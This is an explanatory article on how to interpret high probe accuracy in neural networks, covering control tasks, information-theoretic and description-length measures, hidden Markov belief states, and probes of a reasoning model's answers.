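# Interpreting High Probe Accuracy: Whether a Probe Reveals What a Model Represents

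## What a probe is and what it could mean for a model to represent something

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech or the position of a piece on a game board, from a neural network's internal states. The network stays fixed while the probe learns. Probes are often very accurate, but researchers disagree about whether high accuracy shows that the network represents the property, or even that it has recovered the structure of whatever process produced its training data. They disagree partly because "represents" can mean several different things.

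### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next one. Training adjusts the weights. An *activation* is the vector that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. A network that reads sequences has one activation for every symbol at every layer.

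Suppose a machine has two settings, A and B, and prints a 0 or a 1 at every tick. In setting A it prints 0 with probability 70 percent, and in setting B it prints 1 with probability 70 percent. Between ticks it switches settings with probability 5 percent. This is a hidden Markov model, which *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) defines as an unobserved Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on its present one) that generates a sequence of observations. A network receives the printed symbols and learns to predict the next one. The setting is a *latent variable* because it helps generate the data but the network never receives it. The *generative structure* is the latent variables plus the rules that link them to each other and to the observations. Here it consists of the two settings, the 5 percent chance of switching and the probabilities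 of printing each symbol in each setting. Real experiments have the same setup, and *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) points out that the model in them also gets only the data, not the hidden structure behind it.

Do the network's activations carry the setting? Whoever built the machine can log its settings, so the question has a test. Run the machine many times, feed the symbols to the trained network, and store the activation $h$ at one chosen layer beside the setting the machine was really in. A linear probe then computes

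$$p(A) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the probe gave to the true setting. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out this recipe for image classifiers, with one row of weights for each class. They noted that the fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

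A probe's accuracy should be measured on data it was not trained on, because activations are long vectors and a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training set by chance. In the example, the experimenter has to hold out whole sequences, since neighbouring positions in a sequence share nearly all their past and usually their setting too.

Suppose the probe predicts the right setting at 76 percent of the held-out positions. Guessing gets 50 percent, and the rule "A after a 0, B after a 1" gets 70 percent without the network. No method can get 100 percent because the symbols are noisy; the best attainable accuracy is called the Bayes ceiling. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, uses an imaginary score of 87.8 to show that a score can't be called high or low without something to compare it with. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) observes that a probe, which maps activations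 to a property, ignores every other source of variation in the activations. A model fitted in the opposite direction would show how much of that variation the property explains. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect on a property that explains only a small part of the variation in a layer's activations.

### How the method spread

Alain and Bengio gave probes their name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Belinkov traces the idea to earlier work in 2015 by Köhn, and separately by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Alain and Bengio's contribution was to treat the probe as a general instrument for any layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that a linear probe's error in predicting the image's category fell with almost no reversals, from 99 percent on the raw pixels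 to 94 percent after the first block of layers, 77 percent about halfway up and 31 percent at the last block.

The probes kept improving from layer to layer, even though a layer computes its output from the layer below and so cannot contain more information about the image. (This is the data processing inequality: if $X \to Y \to Z$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information.) Alain and Bengio explained that a linear probe measures the form of the information, not its amount. They compared a photograph of a lion printed as a picture with the same photograph printed as computer code. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to recognize the lion and escape.

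Probing then became popular in the study of language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates its peak to 2016–2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles, sentence length and many other properties in the layers of language networks. It surely helped that the network needs no retraining, that one pass over the data yields activations for any number of probes, and that linguists had already labelled large bodies of text. Researchers found a long list of properties with probes, but were uncertain what finding them meant.

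### Five claims that a high score is taken to support

In the example, someone who reports a high score for the machine's setting might have any of these claims in mind.

1. Decodability: a probe of a stated kind predicts the property from the activations better than chance.
2. Learning: training put the property there.
3. Predictive sufficiency: the activations hold what an optimal predictor must track.
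4. Use: the model's output depends on the property as the activations carry it.
5. Shared structure: the model has the same latent variables and rules as the process that made the data.

The claims become more ambitious down the list, and the two-setting machine shows how each can hold while the next fails.

A property can be decodable from a network that has learned nothing. If the network has random weights and no training, its activations still differ according to whether the latest symbol was a 0 or a 1, and that difference is enough for a linear probe to identify the setting 70 percent of the time. Alain and Bengio found a similar effect in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, where the probes' test error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent from the lower to the higher random layers.

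Now suppose that random weights let only the latest symbol through to the chosen layer, and that training teaches the network to take a majority vote over the last three. The probe's accuracy rises from 70 to about 76 percent because of training. Predictive sufficiency still fails, because the vote ignores older symbols that are also evidence about the setting. A long run of 0s followed by 1, 1, 0 and a long run of 1s followed by a single 0 both end in 110, so the vote is the same for both. But an optimal predictor would put the chance of another 0 at 60 percent after the first sequence and 38 percent after the second. Such a predictor has to track the probability of setting A given everything printed so far (its belief state). *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) states the general condition: a summary of the past is enough if it supports the same expectations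 about the future as the entire past does. On a loose reading, a verbatim copy of the sequence would meet this condition, so a claim of predictive sufficiency, like one of decodability, has to name the kind of probe that can read the summary out. For example, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* mentions a transformer with hand-set weights that solved its prediction task perfectly, although its belief states were not linearly represented.

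Predictive sufficiency can hold even when the model doesn't use the information. The chosen layer might encode the probability of A along one direction while later layers ignore that direction and compute their forecast from a copy of the symbols that is also passed forward. Erasing the direction (an intervention) would then not change the forecast. Barez and colleagues describe this possibility as information left over from earlier processing. In an experiment that Belinkov reports, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property, which comes close to a real instance of unused information.

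Finally, even if the activations hold the probability of A and the forecast depends on it, the network need not have the machine's own structure. Suppose we replace setting A with two settings, A1 and A2, that both print as A did, and toss a coin to choose between them at every tick the machine would have spent in A. The new machine produces sequences with exactly the same statistics, so no network could learn from the sequences which machine produced them. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* calls a model unidentifiable when a different one generates the same distribution of observations, and notes that adding dummy states or renaming states always produces such a model. Whether a model is identifiable therefore becomes an interesting question only after one restricts the candidates, for instance by fixing the number of hidden states.

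The rival machine need not be a trivial variant. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) deals with machines whose states are groups of pasts that imply the same future. Described that way, the two-setting machine has infinitely many states, because each further 0 in a run raises the forecast slightly. Rivals can also differ in when they print a symbol. The hidden Markov models in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) emit a symbol while moving from one state to the next, and one can rewrite the two-setting machine in that form without changing its output. A claim of shared structure therefore needs support beyond the fit to the sequences, such as a restriction on the candidates or a test in conditions where the rivals behave differently.

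The list ranks the claims by ambition, but a more ambitious claim need not imply the less ambitious ones. For example, later layers could well use the latest symbol when it reaches them through an untrained layer, which would be use without learning.

### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have long disagreed about what makes an internal state a representation, but many accept three conditions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns each condition into a test that uses probes. The tests apply to a system $S$ that performs a task $D$, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. Harding treats the whole pattern of activations across those inputs, $h(D)$, as what might represent a property $Z$, because a single vector, like a message, is informative only relative to the others that could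 have occurred instead.

The Information criterion requires that the pattern "bears information about" $Z$. Harding counts it as met when someone can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on held-out inputs falls below a threshold. The justification is short. The mutual information between property and activation is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy can never be smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$. A low loss therefore guarantees a certain amount of mutual information.

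The Use criterion requires that the system use this information to perform the task. To test it, researchers edit the activation so that every plausible probe for $Z$ becomes less certain while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. The system's output should then get worse in the way we would expect from losing $Z$ in particular. Harding presents this as an ideal that experiments can approximate to varying degrees, since nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property.

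Misrepresentation, the criterion least familiar in machine learning, requires that an activation could, at least in principle, get $Z$ wrong. Harding imagines a language model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If that explanation is right, editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

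The Information criterion corresponds to decodability, and the Use criterion to the claim of the same name. No criterion covers learning, but one of the background accounts Harding draws on, by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, ties representation to behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The criteria don't require optimal prediction or shared structure. A model could satisfy all of them for the setting of the two-setting machine while keeping only a crude three-symbol vote, and so count as representing the setting without having captured the machine.

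The five claims do not, however, cover misrepresentation. Suppose the machine is in A but prints several 1s, and the activations favour B. Pushing them towards A would improve the forecast, so by Harding's test the network has misrepresented the setting. Yet it may have computed the probability of A correctly from the symbols it had. Harding's framework allows either verdict, because the "true label" of an input may be a probability distribution, but the experimenter has to decide whether the network is meant to represent the actual setting or the probability of each setting. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

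### Two attitudes to easy readout

Most of the dispute concerns linear probes. One view is that being able to read out a property with a weighted sum is good evidence that the model represents it. The other is that easy readout is evidence only that the information is available.

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, when they began to train classifiers on brain recordings. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) uses the term "decoder's dictum" for the view that if information can be decoded from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. The paper reconstructs the argument for the dictum before rejecting it. According to that argument, if a brain region represents something in its pattern of activity, the rest of the brain must have some way to decode it. Neurons plausibly decode by forming weighted sums of their inputs, as a linear classifier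 does, so whatever the classifier can read is already in a form the brain could use. Some researchers go further and define explicit representation as linear readability.

They object that linear classifiers use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one brain-scanning study, a classifier identified the direction of visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but 65 percent from V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. Decoding from scans can also miss what a region represents. It failed to recover the identity of a face from certain face-sensitive regions of the macaque brain, although recordings from single cells showed that these regions represent it strongly.

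This carries over only partly to artificial networks. Brain scans blur together the activity of many cells, whereas a probe on a network reads the same numbers that the next layer receives, and that layer begins by forming weighted sums of them. This makes the first attitude more reasonable for networks than for brains. The problem of greed remains, however, because a probe can show that a unit higher up could read the property without showing that any unit does.

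*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes on a network trained on records of games of Othello, the board game. The probes reached only 62–75 percent accuracy when they had to tell black pieces from white, but 99 percent when they had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The two descriptions contain the same information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. An adherent of the first attitude will say that the probes found the terms in which the network represents the board. A sceptic will answer that the score shows which format is convenient for a probe, and that the network's reliance on that format needs separate proof. Lee and colleagues accept the sceptic's reasoning, saying that probes can show that a representation has formed but not that the network uses it. Barez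 and colleagues likewise accept probing as a way to establish that information is present, to compare layers and to generate hypotheses, but not as proof that a model uses what the probe finds or, when accuracy is low, that the property is missing.

If easy readout is good evidence of representation, linear probes should mostly do poorly on untrained networks, and editing an activation along a direction found by a probe should usually change the output to match. If easy readout shows only that the information is available, probes should often score high on untrained networks too, and editing along many of the directions should leave the output unchanged. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network is early but modest evidence for the second view, because the categories were simple and the input alone already allowed 92 percent accuracy.

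## How much of the accuracy is the probe's own work

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so its score depends on what it learned from them as well as on the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about a 2019 paper on this problem, compares the network to a camera. An image classifier can learn to label a camera's photographs, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to classify images. A language model might likewise only reformat its input, leaving the probe to learn to tell nouns from verbs.

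### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave this worry a mathematical form. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a network's activations and a property. Let $X$ be a sentence, $Z$ the part of speech of one of its words, and $h$ the activations that BERT, a language model in wide use at the time, computes for the sentence. BERT always computes the same activations for the same sentence, so $h$ is a function of $X$, and the data processing inequality gives

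$$I(Z;h) \le I(Z;X).$$

Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then there is a function $g$ that recovers the sentence from them, $X = g(h)$, and the inequality applies a second time:

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;g(h)) \le I(Z;h).$$

Both lines can hold only if the two quantities are equal, so the activations carry exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. The same is true of any other property, and of any network that produces different activations for different inputs, including an untrained one.

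What, then, makes probes do better on some networks than on others? *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a result by Zhu and Rudzicz, who split a probe's expected cross-entropy into three parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(Z) - I(Z;h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(Z \mid h)\,\|\,q(Z \mid h))\big].$$

The uncertainty $H(Z)$ depends only on the labels, and by the argument above, the mutual information is the same for every network that gives different inputs different representations. Only the last term can differ between these networks. It measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$, and it shrinks to zero for a probe with unlimited capacity and training data. Such a probe would get the same score on all these networks. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They also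 reject the question of whether a successful probe has found linguistic structure or merely learned the task, because the two are equivalent when measured by information. They recommend using the most accurate probe available.

In the two-setting machine, if an activation identifies the whole sequence of 0s and 1s, an unlimited probe can recover the sequence, calculate the probability of setting A from it and reach the Bayes ceiling, even if the network never computed that probability.

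### Whether different inputs give different activations

The argument assumes that every activation is unique. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, and they set aside the limited precision of computers. But having enough vectors doesn't guarantee uniqueness, because a layer that carries only the latest symbol of a binary sequence maps infinitely many sequences to two vectors.

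*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer, the kind of language model that reads text from left to right, produces different last-position activations for any two different prompts. The squared distance between these activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, so random initial weights fall outside the zero-distance set with probability one. Training preserves this property because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume into that set. The proof requires a finite context length and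 smooth activation functions.

They then ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions; the smallest distances were far above their threshold of $10^{-6}$. Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two words the same embedding, and rounding the numbers could also cause one. Yet *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions at any layer of the LLaMA-3 and Qwen models it covers, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. The proof doesn't cover BERT, the example Pimentel and colleagues use, because BERT processes text in both directions. But the assumption is sound for the language models that people mostly probe today.

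The recovery function $g$ may still be far beyond what any probe that anyone would train could compute. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered exact prompts from activations with an algorithm that rebuilds the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the stored activation. The algorithm needs the model and the activations at every position of a layer, whereas a typical probe receives one vector and no model. Recovering a prompt from its last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

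### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that a trained probe can extract less information than the activations contain. They probed multilingual BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about the part of speech as the word alone does. However, in six of the languages the probe did no better with BERT than with fastText, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set, and called for a rigorous account of how easy a property is to extract.

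Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, proposed one. They replace the ideal observer of information theory with a learner who starts with a prior over a family of probes, sees a set $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples and updates on them. The Bayesian mutual information is

$$I_\theta(h \to Z \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Z \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Z \mid h, d_N).$$

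Each $H_\theta$ is the learner's cross-entropy in bits, computed without the activation in the first term and with it in the second. It is averaged over the labels as they actually occur, so confident but false beliefs increase it.

The quantity can be negative. Suppose $Z$ is a coin toss, and the learner sees a second, unrelated coin but believes the two will match with probability 2/3. The learner's cross-entropy is 1 bit if it ignores the second coin and about 1.085 bits if it relies on that coin, so the quantity is about $-0.085$ bits.

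This measure is useful here because it does not obey the data processing inequality. A network can make its input more informative to a learner with limited data, although it cannot add information in the ordinary sense. With a neutral prior, the value starts at zero. If the learner's family of probes includes the true relation, the value approaches the ordinary mutual information as $N$ grows, and so it eventually stops distinguishing between networks that preserve the same information. (If the family doesn't include the true relation, the value approaches the most that the family can extract.) Networks that preserve the same information can still differ in how fast the value rises with $N$. If a network stored the probability of setting A along one direction, a linear probe would approach its final score after relatively few labelled ticks. If the network stored the raw symbols, the probe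 would first have to learn how much weight to give each one.

Pimentel and Cotterell drew such curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, from a single labelled example up to the full corpus. They included random vectors, one fixed vector per word, which identify the word as well as fastText does. Probes learned much more slowly from the random vectors than from fastText, but their scores converged towards the fastText score with enough data, as the theory predicts. In English, probes extracted parts of speech more easily from the language model ALBERT than from BERT or the related model RoBERTa. With very little data, BERT and related models had negative values for grammatical relations between words, because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors.

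This answers the data-processing argument better than insisting on linear probes does, because the number of layers in a probe is a crude measure of difficulty. But the curve still depends on the chosen prior and family of probes. A steep curve shows that the information is easy for that kind of learner to extract, and the learner may or may not resemble the later layers of the network.

### Control tasks for part-of-speech tagging

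Another way to judge a probe's accuracy is to measure how accurate the probe can be on labels that have nothing to do with the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this with a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, a recurrent language model, and an English corpus in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word, in the corpus.
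2. Draw a random tag for each type, with about the same frequencies as the real tags have.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in training and test sentences alike. If "run" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb everywhere, whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and score it on the test sentences.

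The selectivity of the probe is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up for the experiment. To predict a tag, the probe has to identify the word from its activation and have memorised the tag assigned to that word. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus what the probe would get right by chance on the rest.

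On ELMo's first layer, with hidden layers of 1,000 units, they obtained these percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than twenty points on the random ones. A probe that can memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary decisions might owe some of its accuracy on the real tags to memorisation. The same concern applies to the linear probe, which scores 71.2 percent on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang also probed for syntax by asking which word each word depends on. In the control version, a random rule makes each word type always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the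 random rule (93.0 percent) than on real grammar (92.3 percent).

Selectivity can also change how one compares layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent versus 96.6), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a clue to the tag. According to the blog post, the numbers fit this explanation but don't confirm it.

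### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, objected that accuracy separated real labels from random ones only after one shrank the probe or its training set. They proposed measuring the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In the version that they call the online code, the two agree beforehand on a probe design, a random seed and a training method. Alice sends the labels of the first $m$ examples without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those examples, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, so that a label costs few bits if the probe gave it a high probability. They retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. The total length is

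$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(z_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $B$ is the number of blocks, $z_j$ and $h_j$ are the label and the activation of example $j$, and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. In the experiments the first block was 0.1 percent of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled at every step. With 45 tags an uncompressed label costs about 5.5 bits. If the tags follow a pattern that a probe can pick up from a few hundred examples, nearly everything after the first blocks is cheap. The code length is thus a sum over a learning curve, much like the curves of Pimentel and Cotterell.

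Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the larger probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

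At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code for the random tags is almost twice as long because the probe needs a great many examples to learn them. Of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, eight had higher accuracy on the random tags at this layer, but none gave them a shorter code. Code length also distinguished layer 1 from layer 2, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the random seed. A second coding method, which removes units that the probe can do without, gave similar results. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

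Pimentel and Cotterell point out that the code length grows without limit as the dataset grows, so one can compare lengths only for the same set of labels. Their own measure settles at a fixed value. This drawback of code length matters little when comparing layers on one corpus.

### Objections to random labels

Pimentel and colleagues think control tasks are a strange way to judge probes. A control task gives every word a single tag, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table, with no learned parameters, that returns the tag a word had in training and gives any new word the most common tag. Choosing a probe for its selectivity then means choosing one that is bad at lookup. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language partly means having memorised its words.

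Their point about ambiguity probably explains the odd result at layer 0. Each word has a single vector there, which fully determines its random tag but not its real tag, because the real tag also depends on the sentence. Their point about memory is a persuasive argument against selecting probes by selectivity. It seems weaker against using a control task only as a warning that a probe could have reached its score by looking up words.

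In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested a method that uses no separate classifier. They kept the weights of GPT-2, a language model, fixed and gave it 200 trainable vectors, followed by the sentence and then the word in question. GPT-2's prediction of the next token, with one special token for each tag, served as the answer. This prompt reached 94.28 percent accuracy on real tags and 74.48 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 19.80. An ordinary probe with hidden layers had a selectivity of 24.43, and a linear one 40.81. By Hewitt and Liang's criterion, the prompt was the least trustworthy of the three, even though it used no separate classifier.

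But when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random numbers, the prompt's score on the random tags fell from 74.48 to 7.66 percent, just above the 6.58 percent from always choosing the most common tag. The probe with hidden layers fell from 69.58 to 45.71 percent, and the linear probe from 48.75 to 35.76. If the probe alone were responsible for success on a control task, it should succeed with any activations. The prompt's original score therefore partly measures how easily a word's identity can be read from the trained network. Results from two layers of ELMo also suggest that the network matters, since the same probe was more selective on the second layer. Low selectivity depends on both the probe and the network, so it doesn't prove that the probe is too powerful.

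Control tasks also assume that the probe has something to memorise. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that they don't suit properties that have no link to the identity of a word. However, researchers can adapt the design. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to a recovery when researchers transplant them. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives every position its own fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so the probe can learn only each position's success rate. A probe that beats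 the second control must be separating successes from failures at the same position.

### A probe that computes the property itself

None of these controls tests whether the probe calculates the property from simpler things that the activations carry. For example, a network could carry the last three symbols of the two-setting machine to some layer as three separate numbers and do nothing else with them. A linear probe could add the three numbers, which amounts to taking a majority vote, and so predict the setting correctly at about 76 percent of positions. If each sequence were labeled by a coin toss instead, the same probe would be right about half the time on new sequences. Its selectivity would be about 26 points, even though the probe computed the majority vote and the network did not.

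A probe can memorise labels for items it has seen, or it can compute labels for new items by applying a rule. Random labels follow no rule, so a probe that computes fails on them just as one that only reads the representation does. Hewitt and Liang may have found a probe that computes. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", their larger probe, which had a hidden layer, often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while their linear probe did so much less. They suspect that the larger probe detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them, though Pimentel and colleagues reply that it made fewer mistakes overall.

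Many recent controls test even less than Hewitt and Liang's, because their random labels don't recur. If the test inputs are new and their labels are independent of everything in the training set, no probe can beat chance, however much it can memorize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual test a random answer letter and takes a selectivity above 25 points as a sign that the result is not an artefact of the probe family. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), with labels shuffled between sequences, the control probe scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent on parity (whether a count is odd or even), while the real probe scored at least 99.97 percent. Selectivity in such designs is the real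 score minus a constant known in advance. In some of the tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the training and test sets share no word sequences, the control probe does worse than a constant guess, and selectivity comes out higher than the real probe's score.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and trained probes to predict which of four letters it would finally choose from its activations up to some point. Their attention probe learns how much weight to give the activation at each position, then pools the weighted activations and classifies the result. It was right 87.98 percent of the time on held-out questions. A linear probe on single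 positions was right 31.85 percent of the time, and an attention probe trained on random labels 28.24 percent. According to Goodfire's web page for the paper, guessing gives 25 percent.

The failure on random labels does not support Boppana and colleagues' inference that their probes read out information and do no extra computation. They describe the control probe as unable to predict the model's final answer, but a probe trained on random letters would be unable to do that even if it had memorised every training question. It would also have failed if they had scored it against random letters for the held-out questions. A probe that could work out the answers by itself would have produced the same 28.24 percent when trained on random letters. The real probe's success on questions it had never seen does rule out memorising here.

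Still, the probe is unlikely to be working out the answers on its own. It is a small model trained on at most about 5,000 questions, far too few for it to learn history and chemistry. The differences between layers are better evidence. Attention probes fail on roughly the first 20 layers of DeepSeek-R1 and then improve sharply. The early layers hold at least as much information about the text as the later ones, so if the probe could solve the questions from the text, it should have succeeded there too. The argument is weaker for GPT-OSS, the other large model in the study, because probes on its first few layers had some success.

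It is harder to rule out that the probe does a simpler computation. DeepSeek-R1 might evaluate each of the four options separately, at the place where it appears in the question, and the probe might then compare the results. Boppana and colleagues interpret the gap between 31.85 and 87.98 percent as a sign that the answer is represented at particular positions, which the attention probe learns to find. The gap could equally arise because the probe combines partial information from several positions. The 87.98 percent is also an average over the whole chain of reasoning, and near the end the text itself often reveals the answer. Accuracy at early positions is more informative, and there the probe was much more accurate than a second language model given only the text written so far.

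Boppana and colleagues also ran a check without a probe. They cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning short and made it answer at once. On MMLU, it often gave its eventual answer even when they did this at the very start. When the forced answer and the probe disagreed at that point, the forced answer was more often right. The probe's own learning cannot explain these results. But forcing an answer also lets the model do further processing, so the check shows that the model could produce the answer and leaves open whether it had already chosen it. A control for the probe would need labels that depend on combining facts from two or more positions in a way that DeepSeek-R1 had no reason to. If an attention probe could learn those labels, it could also have assembled the answer itself.

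## The best possible accuracy and what reaching it shows

Controls on a probe estimate how much of its accuracy could come from the probe itself. Interpreting that accuracy also requires knowing the Bayes ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could achieve from the same information. This ceiling can be so low that 55 percent is close to the best possible. Researchers can calculate it exactly if they built the process that generated the data.

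### Hidden Markov models and belief states

*On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* describes a hidden Markov model by a starting probability for each state and two matrices. The first matrix gives the probability $T_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and the second gives the probability $E_{ix}$ that state $i$ emits the symbol $x$. At each step $t$, the current state $s_t$ emits a symbol $x_t$, and the model then moves to its next state.

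Take the two-setting machine again with rounder numbers. It starts in A or B with equal probability, stays in its state with probability 0.9, and prints the matching symbol (0 for A, 1 for B) with probability 0.8. Someone who knows these numbers but sees only the symbols can keep a belief state by repeating two steps. Write $b_t^-(i)$ for the probability of state $i$ just before $x_t$ appears, and $b_t^+(i)$ for its probability just after. Then

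$$b_t^+(i) = \frac{b_t^-(i)\,E_{i x_t}}{\sum_k b_t^-(k)\,E_{k x_t}}, \qquad b_{t+1}^-(j) = \sum_i b_t^+(i)\,T_{ij}.$$

The first step is Bayes' rule applied to the new symbol. The second allows for the chance that the machine has moved.

Suppose the first symbol is 0. The belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and accounting for the possible move then lowers it to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If the second symbol is also 0, the two states get weights of $0.74 \times 0.8 = 0.592$ and $0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.052$, and the belief in A becomes $0.592/0.644 = 0.919$. If the second symbol is 1, the weights are 0.148 and 0.208, and the belief in A drops to 0.416.

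*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* packs both steps into one formula,

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\eta$ is the belief as a row of numbers, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of printing $x$ and moving from one given state to another. The denominator is the probability of $x$, so the calculation that updates the belief also gives the forecast. The formula needs only the old belief and the new symbol, never the older symbols.

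Even an observer who knows exactly how the machine works has to do this work. It is more complicated than what the machine does, because the machine is always in one of two states, while the observer's belief can take infinitely many values. A network trained on the symbols has to learn how the machine behaves and then, for each new sequence, work out which state the machine is in.

### The Bayes ceiling

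The best guess at the hidden state is the one with the highest probability under the belief, and that probability is also the chance that the guess is right. Averaging it over all sequences gives the Bayes ceiling:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i P(s_t = i \mid \text{symbols seen})\Big].$$

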